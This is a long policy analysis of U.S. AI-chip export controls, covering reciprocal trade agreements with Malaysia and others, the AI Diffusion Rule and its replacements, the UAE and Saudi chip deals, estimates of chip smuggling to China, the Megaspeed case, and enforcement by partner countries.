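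Taiwan's agreement matters most for chip production. Taiwan already had export controls and a list of restricted users, so it has less to set up. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative negotiates for the United States, but its *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* names the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office as the formal parties. The two governments use these bodies because they have no diplomatic relations.

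None of the ten agreements takes effect until both sides complete their legal procedures and notify each other. CCIA's comparison shows that their enforcement clauses are also very similar. The parties consult first if practicable, and then the offended party can act under its own law. Bangladesh accepted a more explicit penalty. If it breaks any provision and consultations fail, the United States may bring back the April 2025 tariff on some or all Bangladeshi exports.

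The United States has looser arrangements with Britain, the European Union, India and South Korea. CCIA describes these as frameworks for further negotiation. The British text states that it is not legally binding.

### What happened after the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. U.S. customs stopped collecting the IEEPA tariffs four days later. Trump replaced them with a 10% tariff on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which can last only 150 days without Congress's approval. Most Malaysian goods now faced a lower tariff than the 19% Malaysia had negotiated.

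In March, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the agreement "null and void", according to Stock. RANE, a risk analysis company, cites a *Nikkei Asia* report that he called it "no longer applicable". Stock concludes that Malaysia was the first country in the region to formally leave such a deal, but RANE notes that neither government had produced a written notice of termination.

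The missing notice may matter less than it seems, because Article 7.5 is for leaving an agreement already in force, and Malaysia had never ratified this one. It could decline to ratify. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* calls the agreement "legally binding", but Malaysia's duties under Article 5.2 would begin only after ratification. Until then, under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat the agreement's purpose unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

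The phrase "null and void" was nonetheless doubtful. The court decided what IEEPA, a U.S. statute, allows the president to do. It did not rule on the agreements, and Article 5.2 does not make export control alignment depend on IEEPA. The two governments could still ratify the text as it stands, although the ruling took away Malaysia's main reason to do so.

Both governments have since used the agreement when it suited them. In March, USTR opened investigations of Malaysia under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices. A 10% tariff over forced labour took effect on 24 July. On 25 November, USTR proposed tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that USTR is considering up to 25% if it finds the talks and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory.

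Johari, who had declared the agreement void, now insists that total tariffs must not exceed the 19% promised in it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). On 1 December he warned that the total could reach 28% if the United States added the new 18% to the existing 10%, according to The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026). The total will probably be lower because, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), USTR took the existing duties into account when it set the new rate.

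Malaysia's legal case for the 19% ceiling is weak even if the agreement still stands, because Article 7.4 allows additional tariffs against unfair trade practices. Its political case is better. The United States has capped its proposed tariffs on several other partners at the rates in their trade deals, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). USTR plans a public hearing on 25 January 2027, and MITI expects the final rate in the first quarter. Anwar said in December that Malaysia would keep negotiating.

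### The trouble with using a tariff as the reward

The ruling removed the reward for all partners, whether or not they had kept their promises. Malaysia, which had promised to follow all U.S. export controls, briefly faced the same 10% tariff as countries that had promised nothing. The ruling also weakened the penalties. The agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia and Bangladesh all let the United States restore the April 2025 tariff rates in certain cases, but the order that set those rates relied on powers the president does not have.

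Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did better because they had obtained relief from tariffs on particular industries under a different law, the Trade Expansion Act, whose Section 232 covers threats to national security. The court left those tariffs in place, so relief from them was still valuable. Malaysia and Cambodia had obtained only a promise that the United States would consider their agreements in future Section 232 decisions. A new tariff on chips could still put pressure on Malaysia, which exported RM56.2 billion worth of semiconductors to the United States in 2024, according to MITI.

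Section 301 gives the administration a way to rebuild its general tariffs on a firmer legal basis. Under the November proposals, Vietnam, India and Singapore would each face a lower ceiling if they concluded a reciprocal trade agreement. Singapore's, for example, would fall from 20% to 10%. But a partner has good reason to be wary of permanently changing its export law in return. Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, notes that federal courts had already cut back the administration's tariff programme twice that year.

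Tariffs are also a clumsy way to enforce chip controls. The Malaysian agreement covers dairy products, cars, digital taxes and about $70 billion of Malaysian investment in the United States, so the United States has to weigh export controls against many other demands. The Section 301 cases concern excess capacity and forced labour, so Malaysia could stop all chip smuggling and still face those tariffs, or satisfy USTR on trade while doing little about chips.

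Tariffs have the advantage of putting pressure on countries that buy little controlled American technology. They also produced broad promises quickly. Malaysia and Indonesia agreed to align with U.S. controls within eleven months of Trump's tariff announcement, whereas in the 1980s most neutral European countries refused to control goods that their own companies made. But there is little sign so far that losing the agreement has hurt Malaysian exporters enough to make their government revive its promise. Trade between Malaysia and the United States grew by 39.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade surges despite extra tariffs* (2026).

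Malaysia's own permit requirement for exports of American AI chips did not depend on the tariff, so the Supreme Court's ruling did not affect it. The government had introduced the requirement under the Strategic Trade Act in July 2025, three months before it signed the agreement.

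## Offering AI chips in return for government assurances

The United States can also offer a partner AI chips in return for a government assurance. The partner may agree to bring its export controls closer to the American ones as well. BIS decides who may buy the chips, so this offer does not depend on the tariff powers that the Supreme Court rejected. In January 2025 the Biden administration offered this exchange to most of the world in a single rule. The Trump administration abandoned the rule and has instead negotiated country by country, mainly with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

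### How a government could double its cap

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was meant to set the export and security terms for the AI market, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). It let 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, buy chips without a national limit. China and the other countries under a U.S. arms embargo could expect to be refused. Every other country, including Poland, Israel, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, had a cap on the chips it could buy.

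BIS set the cap at 790 million TPP per country for the years 2025 to 2027, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, has the same TPP as the H200, about 15,800, so the cap in chips was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further applications. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year for one buyer did not count toward the cap. If the country's government gave assurances to the United States, BIS could as much as double the cap, to 1.58 billion TPP or roughly 100,000 chips, by the calculation in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

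The Biden White House said a government had to align its export controls, clean energy efforts and technology security with the United States. The clause on raising the cap listed no specific promises, and the words "up to" left BIS free to offer less than double. The rule also had a list for countries that had already given assurances, but it was empty when BIS published the rule.

A government could gain more than six times as many chips by getting one of its companies approved as by doubling its cap. A data centre company in a capped country could apply to become a National Validated End User, a buyer BIS had vetted in advance. Each approved company could have the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. These chips did not count towards the national cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

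The text was unclear about whether such a company needed its government's help. One clause required an arrangement between the two governments and let BIS revoke the company's status if either government ended the arrangement. Another said only that the United States might seek assurances first. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper (Harithas, 2025), describes assurances as "strongly encouraged".

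The conditions for companies were much more detailed than those for governments. An approved company had to:

- have no ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence bodies that the EAR restrict
- stop depending on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies
- count its chips and send BIS a list of its customers twice a year
- show that it could prove its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers
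- open its records to U.S. officials, including on site
- obtain an outside security certification every year

Harithas objected that the rule kept capped countries permanently behind. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement, but the rule offered no path into the group of countries without caps. Harithas expected some of these countries to build a less advanced alternative together, even though Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short run.

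Harithas also argued that the cap would shrink as chips improved, because 50,000 H100s have the same total TPP as about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. But by that measure the smaller number of newer chips would provide the same computing power, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. The cap would have hurt mainly because it stayed fixed while companies elsewhere bought more computing power every year.

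Governments had little time to take up the offer. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

The rule nonetheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. GAO decided that the instruction not to enforce it was a rule under the law requiring agencies to report new rules to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS had not reported the instruction. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting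 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The draft rule of early 2026

Meanwhile, BIS had tried to write a replacement. On 26 February 2026 it sent the White House budget office a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rules. The draft was 129 pages long and was the agency's sixth version, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. The government never published it, so public knowledge of its terms comes from press reports.

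Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) describes a proposal under which companies would have needed U.S. permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Close allies would have lost their exemption. The conditions would have depended on how many chips a buyer wanted, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters, who cited a document that Reuters had seen. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives a second-hand account based on Bloomberg and other outlets.

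| Number of chips | Reuters | Bloomberg and others, according to Fudan University |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Licence possibly needed, unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them being linked into a larger cluster | Limited exemption |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government | U.S. approval before applying for a licence, for purchases above 1,000 |
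| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by U.S. export control officials as well | The same approval |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in U.S. AI data centres or security guarantees | Security assurances from the host government and matching investment in U.S. AI |

The accounts differ most on the largest projects. According to Reuters, a government might have been able to offer security guarantees instead of investing in the United States. According to the Fudan account, it had to do both, so a country that could not afford the investment could not have hosted a project of that size. Reuters also reported that governments would have to give assurances for much smaller purchases, whereas the Fudan account mentions them only for the largest. Some of the differences may be because reporters saw or emphasised different parts of a draft that was still changing.

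The top threshold is very high if chips are counted in GB300s, as in Fudan University's account. By Harithas's conversion, 200,000 GB300s have the TPP of about 750,000 H100s, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved company by the end of 2027. The draft would have required licenses for more countries, but the reports do not mention national caps. A wealthy government that accepted the conditions could therefore have obtained far more computing power than under the Diffusion Rule.

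Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the draft could help prevent diversion. But because it applied everywhere, he suspected that the administration wanted it for "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The demand for investment supports this suspicion, because building data centres in the United States does not make it harder to smuggle chips out of data centres abroad.

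The Commerce Department replied that it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had used in the Middle East. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views on export controls. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the government withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. Three days later the Commerce Department opened a programme for American companies to propose complete packages of chips, models and software for export.

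### Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42

The Middle East approach grew out of a deal between two companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose dealings with Huawei and other Chinese firms had worried U.S. officials. After consulting both governments, the companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, in which G42 made its commitments to Microsoft rather than to either government.

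The companies did not publish the agreement. Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and take a dispute to arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Many assurances between governments lack such means of enforcement. But Microsoft had also invested $1.5 billion in G42, which gave it a reason to settle problems quietly.

Chip exports still needed licences under the agreement. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to build computing power in the Emirates equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of GB300 chips. Microsoft would own and operate these chips, so the figures do not show how many G42 received for itself.

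### The agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, President Trump announced a technology framework with the Emirates called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The United States would help the Emirates build a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would start at one gigawatt of power and eventually use five, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). G42 would lead a consortium with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

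In May 2025 the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Humain, which arranged to buy chips from Nvidia. That November the U.S. and Saudi governments announced a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. The Commerce Department then approved chip exports to Humain and G42.

Official statements disclose only some terms of these arrangements. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* covers both the published Emirati commitments and the number of chips its sources described.

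| Arrangement | Published terms | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with the Emirates, May 2025 | The Emirates will invest in, build or finance U.S. data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, align its national security rules further with U.S. rules, and prevent diversion of U.S. technology | Possible imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025 |
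| Partnership with Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Saudi access to American AI systems, with protection of U.S. technology from foreign influence | Saudi government assurances as a condition of buying advanced chips |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Purchases equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300 chips, with security and reporting requirements | In some reports, 35,000 chips for each company |

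The published promise on security rules is vague. It names no Emirati law that has to change and sets no deadline. It also does not commit the Emirates to follow the Entity List, whereas Malaysia's agreement partly committed Malaysia to do so. Any more detailed duties would be in text that the two governments have not released.

The investment promise is easier to check, because outsiders can at least compare the sizes of data centres. It also affected early deliveries. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved the first chip sales under the framework after the Emirates made firm plans for matching investment in the United States. Those licences were for American companies' projects and did not include G42.

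The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) also mentions $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment, but describes it as a commitment the Emirates had already made, so this larger figure is less useful for understanding the chip deal.

The November approvals exceeded the Diffusion Rule's national caps. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 35,000 GB300s equal about 132,000 H100s. If each company could buy that many, each country was allowed more than the 100,000 H100s it could have had by doubling its cap. If the companies had to share them equally, each country was allowed about 66,000, or two-thirds of a doubled cap.

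The planned campus is larger still. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that five gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million B200s (The National, 2025). At that rate, the first 200 megawatts would support about 100,000 B200s, with more than twice the computing power that a doubled cap would allow. The comparison is inexact because the Diffusion Rule gave approved companies separate allowances and American companies will use much of the campus.

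### From licences to licence-free chips

BIS went further for the Emirates with its July 2026 rule on licence-free access. The rule covers the Emirati government, G42 and G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It also covers eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and sets no limit on the number of chips. Everyone else in the Emirates still needs a licence, including state-owned companies and government contractors that BIS has not approved. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

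G42 and Core42 have this access only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become U.S. companies by then, they must apply to keep it. BIS did not explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve. If G42 actually moved its legal home to the United States, U.S. authorities might find it easier to demand its records, but they would still need Emirati permission to search its data centres.

The commerce secretary must decide on new applicants within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense and Energy Departments, which can review ordinary licence applications. Freifeld (2026) notes in a Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, that G42's earlier licences were contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the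 new system did not allow for that debate inside the administration.

The published rule also places fewer duties on G42 than the Diffusion Rule would have. It does not require G42 to report its chips twice a year, give BIS a list of customers or obtain an outside security certificate. The unpublished framework may contain such duties, and chips that G42 bought under earlier licences are still subject to those licences' conditions.

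Some limits on Chinese use still apply. Covington points out that the July rule did not lift the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence if they know that someone will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In July, these limits left Chinese companies some room to rent G42's chips for civilian work. In November, BIS introduced a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. The requirement applies worldwide, and G42's special status does not override end-use rules of this kind.

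BIS justified the rule partly by citing the Emirates' commitment to effective export controls, but also cited the country's help in the war with Iran and its investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the chips as a reward for military help. A partner that receives chips for several reasons cannot easily tell how much each promise matters, and may expect to keep the chips even if its export controls weaken.

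Saudi Arabia has not received the same treatment. It remains outside the favoured country group, so Humain still needs licences for advanced chips.

### How many chips have arrived

There is no reliable public total for either country. U.S. law generally keeps information about individual licences confidential, and a licence shows how many chips a company may buy, not how many it has installed. In October 2026 EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, 4% of its planned capacity, should begin operating in 2026. The Emirati ambassador gave the same target in May 2025, so the schedule appeared to be holding.

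The rest depends on supply as well as permission. Hancock (2026) wrote in November, in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, that the Gulf had bet heavily on Nvidia and that turmoil at the company could complicate the Gulf's plans.

### Do the deals buy security or give it away?

Supporters argue that selling chips gives the United States influence. The Emirates wants to build large data centres, has the energy and money to do so, and could buy more from Chinese suppliers if Washington refused. A data centre that uses American chips will need new ones every few years, so its owner has an ongoing reason to keep U.S. officials satisfied. According to Fudan University, officials who favour exports also want more foreign developers to depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running AI on its chips.

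Emirati officials and companies make a similar case. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the arrangement a "gold standard" for cooperation. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes it as a global benchmark for securing American technology. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the July rule would strengthen AI security and called some commentary on it inaccurate.

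Opponents worry about what happens after delivery. BIS can stop the next shipment but cannot retrieve chips already in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The Emirati and Saudi governments both have close economic ties to China. Alibaba's cloud business, for example, operates in Saudi Arabia through a joint venture. Gulf companies also face allegations of links to the Chinese military. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that critics fear G42 could rent its computing power to China.

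Critics also question why the administration agreed to the deals. MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, and called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule. These connections make it harder to trust the administration's judgement that the safeguards are adequate, especially since few of the terms are public. They do not show that G42 has diverted any chips.

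The argument that supplying chips gives the United States influence was strongest while it approved them in limited batches, because it could check what had happened to one batch before licensing the next. Unlimited access without licences weakens that leverage until BIS changes the rule or the April 2027 deadline arrives. The matching investment would ease one of the critics' concerns, since the campus will reduce the American share of computing power less if the Emirates actually finances an equal amount in the United States. However, the investment does not control who uses the computers in Abu Dhabi.

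### The evidence on compliance

Most public statements that the Gulf partners are keeping their promises come from people with an interest in the deals. In the July rule, BIS called the Emirates a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and noted that it has an export control officer there. BIS published no inspection results for G42's data centres. The security and reporting requirements of November 2025 should have given BIS better evidence about G42 and Humain, but the companies' reports are not public.

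The evidence against G42 is also incomplete. When Warren criticised the July rule, she cited "reported concerns" about diversion to China, which are not proof. The Emirates' poor record as a route for chips to Russia is relevant, but it mostly concerns companies that buy and resell goods. A large data centre is easier to inspect because its chips should stay in one place and missing servers are hard to explain. But counting chips does not reveal remote use.

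## Finding and stopping chip smuggling through partner countries

Most AI chip smuggling begins with a sale that looks ordinary. A front company outside China, usually in East or Southeast Asia, orders servers and says it will use them locally. After delivery, it sends them to China, often through other intermediaries. Such a company takes hours or days to set up, but investigators can need years to expose it, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

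The largest American prosecution follows this pattern. U.S. prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a California server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that sent most of them on to China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. The only specific amount that prosecutors say reached China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. A much smaller case is further along, with a plea deal that supports the claim that 1,776 H100 chips handled by a company called Hao Global reached China. The current administration has charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026).

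Chinese law does not forbid reselling the chips, so smugglers risk punishment mainly in the United States and in the countries the chips pass through.

### Estimates of how many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but researchers have made three main public estimates. Two are in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

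| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year, using figures from news reports. They combined the result with an estimate for another smuggling route. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips or servers, though some were probably fake.

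Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. One was to add up allegations of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which covered almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The increase matters most, and it depends on Epoch AI's assumption that investigators and journalists had probably found about a quarter of the diverted computing power, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to detection rates for chip smuggling.

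Epoch AI also estimated the number of chips arriving in China from the number of sellers and their sales, much as CNAS had, with 38 to 150 sellers active in 2024. This gave a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on allegations. The combined range is narrower than either range alone, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated. Some of the same cases appear in both, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

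The three studies also support one another less than the table suggests, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers, and all three rely on much of the same journalism. Together they make it very likely that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips. But they don't establish whether smuggling supplied a modest part of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025 or about a third, as Epoch AI's median implies. None of the figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

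Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue is even weaker indirect evidence of smuggling. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore accounted for 18% of that revenue in 2024, far more than its own AI industry could explain. But Nvidia has said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that it ships almost all of those goods elsewhere.

### Megaspeed

The second-largest case in Epoch AI's list concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Alice Huang founded in 2023. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days, and Megaspeed became its largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips is a good reason to investigate,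 but it does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none reached China.

The Departments of Commerce and Justice gave the official timeline on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed together and interviewed Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

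*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a less flattering account from The New York Times, in which the Commerce Department halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Megaspeed still faced no public charges on 1 December.

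On 23 November BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it complies with U.S. and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

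Publicity probably sped up the listing. It came 17 months after the inspection, but only a week after the joint statement and during a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive had briefly lost his job.

Journalists have since reported more serious evidence. Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, some with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is one of the seven listed companies. Its agreements covered systems built with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as well as computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

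Selling the chips to Alibaba's subsidiary already required a licence, but renting it computing capacity outside China was generally legal until November 2026. Bloomberg's report that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang is more direct evidence of smuggling. But Huang's link to the building does not by itself show that the chips came through Megaspeed.

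The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to name each of the seven companies because the Entity List does not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries. A rule that would extend the list to companies at least half owned by listed firms will remain on hold until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

### What an agreement can require

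An agreement can ask a partner for help at several points between the first sale and a court case.

| Measure | Information that goes in | Who acts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import and reexport permits | The trader's statement of what the goods are and who will receive them | The partner's licensing and customs officials | Traders can lie or not apply |
| Shared customer records | Buyers' names, orders and serial numbers | Both governments, by comparing records | Confidentiality rules may block sharing, and the records end with the last seller who kept them honestly |
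| End-use checks | The declared location and number of chips | BIS officers, with the partner's consent | The chips can leave after the visit |
| Joint investigations | Company, bank and shipping records from both countries | The partner's police and prosecutors, with U.S. agents | They are slow, and the conduct may not be a crime in the partner country |
| Penalties | Evidence of what each person did and knew | Courts, and BIS for fines and blacklisting | Knowledge is hard to prove, and a front company has little to lose |
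| Chip location checks | A signed and timed reply from the chip | The chip's owner or designer, reporting to a government | The chip may not reply |

The measures depend on one another. Inspectors need customer records to know which chips to look for, and prosecutors need inspection results to show that chips are missing. In the Megaspeed case, U.S. officials visited the company about a month after asking Nvidia for its records, because Singapore let them in and took part in the visit.

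Few partner countries get that kind of attention often. Grunewald and Fist found in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They also describe a $120 million order of chips that sat in a Malaysian data centre for some weeks before going to China. An inspector who visited during those weeks would have found everything in place. Repeated visits at short notice would work better, but they require more staff and a partner willing to allow them.

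Manufacturers know more than either government about who buys chips, but U.S. law gives them little reason to check buyers closely. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, so a company that asks fewer questions is harder to prosecute. BIS can fine companies without proving that they knew about a violation, but CNAS reports that the agency is reluctant to do so.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes collecting better information from the first sale onward. The U.S. government would certify distributors, require them to use approved carriers and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones. These steps would make false paperwork harder to use, but they would help less once a buyer had received the chips and decided to resell them.

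### Malaysia's permits and its request for a list

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. Anyone planning to do so must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. Bloomberg had reported on 4 July that the United States was preparing to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, so the new requirement was probably meant in part to avoid those restrictions.

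Suppose a reseller in Johor wants to send a hundred H200s to Hong Kong. Under the rule, it must tell Malaysian officials what the chips are and who will receive them, and the officials can refuse. This works if the reseller applies honestly, but if it declares the chips as ordinary servers, customs officers have to spot a few crates among a great many. Knowing that the reseller had recently received a hundred H200s would help them, but the permit covers chips leaving Malaysia, so it doesn't create a record of who brought them in.

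Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked in parliament on 1 December 2026 how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce the controls when "we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names.

The complaint is only partly convincing. Malaysian customs already receives a declaration for each commercial import, and the government could require importers of AI chips to register. But a declaration may describe the goods only as computers, while Nvidia and its distributors know which chips are in which servers. BIS will also soon know much more, because most buyers in Malaysia have needed a U.S. licence for these chips since 19 November, and each application will name the buyer.

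The commerce secretary can release confidential licence information when that serves the national interest. Caution is reasonable because a leaked list would warn suspects and show competitors who is buying what. The two governments could reduce that risk by sharing the list with only a few Malaysian investigators. An agreement could also require Malaysia to tell the United States which of the chips it had found.

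Malaysia acted quickly when it had the names of specific companies. By 1 December, about a week after BIS listed the seven companies, the government had told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host them, lease them capacity or do business with them. Three of the seven are Malaysian. The same day, however, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped China from investing there. Malaysia is therefore willing to shut out particular companies that Washington suspects, but not Chinese companies as a group, which is how U.S. chip rules treat them.

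### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore has instead used fraud law against suspected chip smugglers. In early 2025, its police arrested three people suspected of lying about the final destination of $390 million worth of servers containing Nvidia chips, which had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Prosecutors charged them with fraud, alleging that they deceived the servers' suppliers about who would use the equipment. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

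Singapore can take this approach without copying American law. Its government has said that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but will not tolerate companies using deception to get around them. Fraud charges let it act on that position. They also expose individuals to prison, which a front company's owners have more reason to fear than losing a company they can replace in days.

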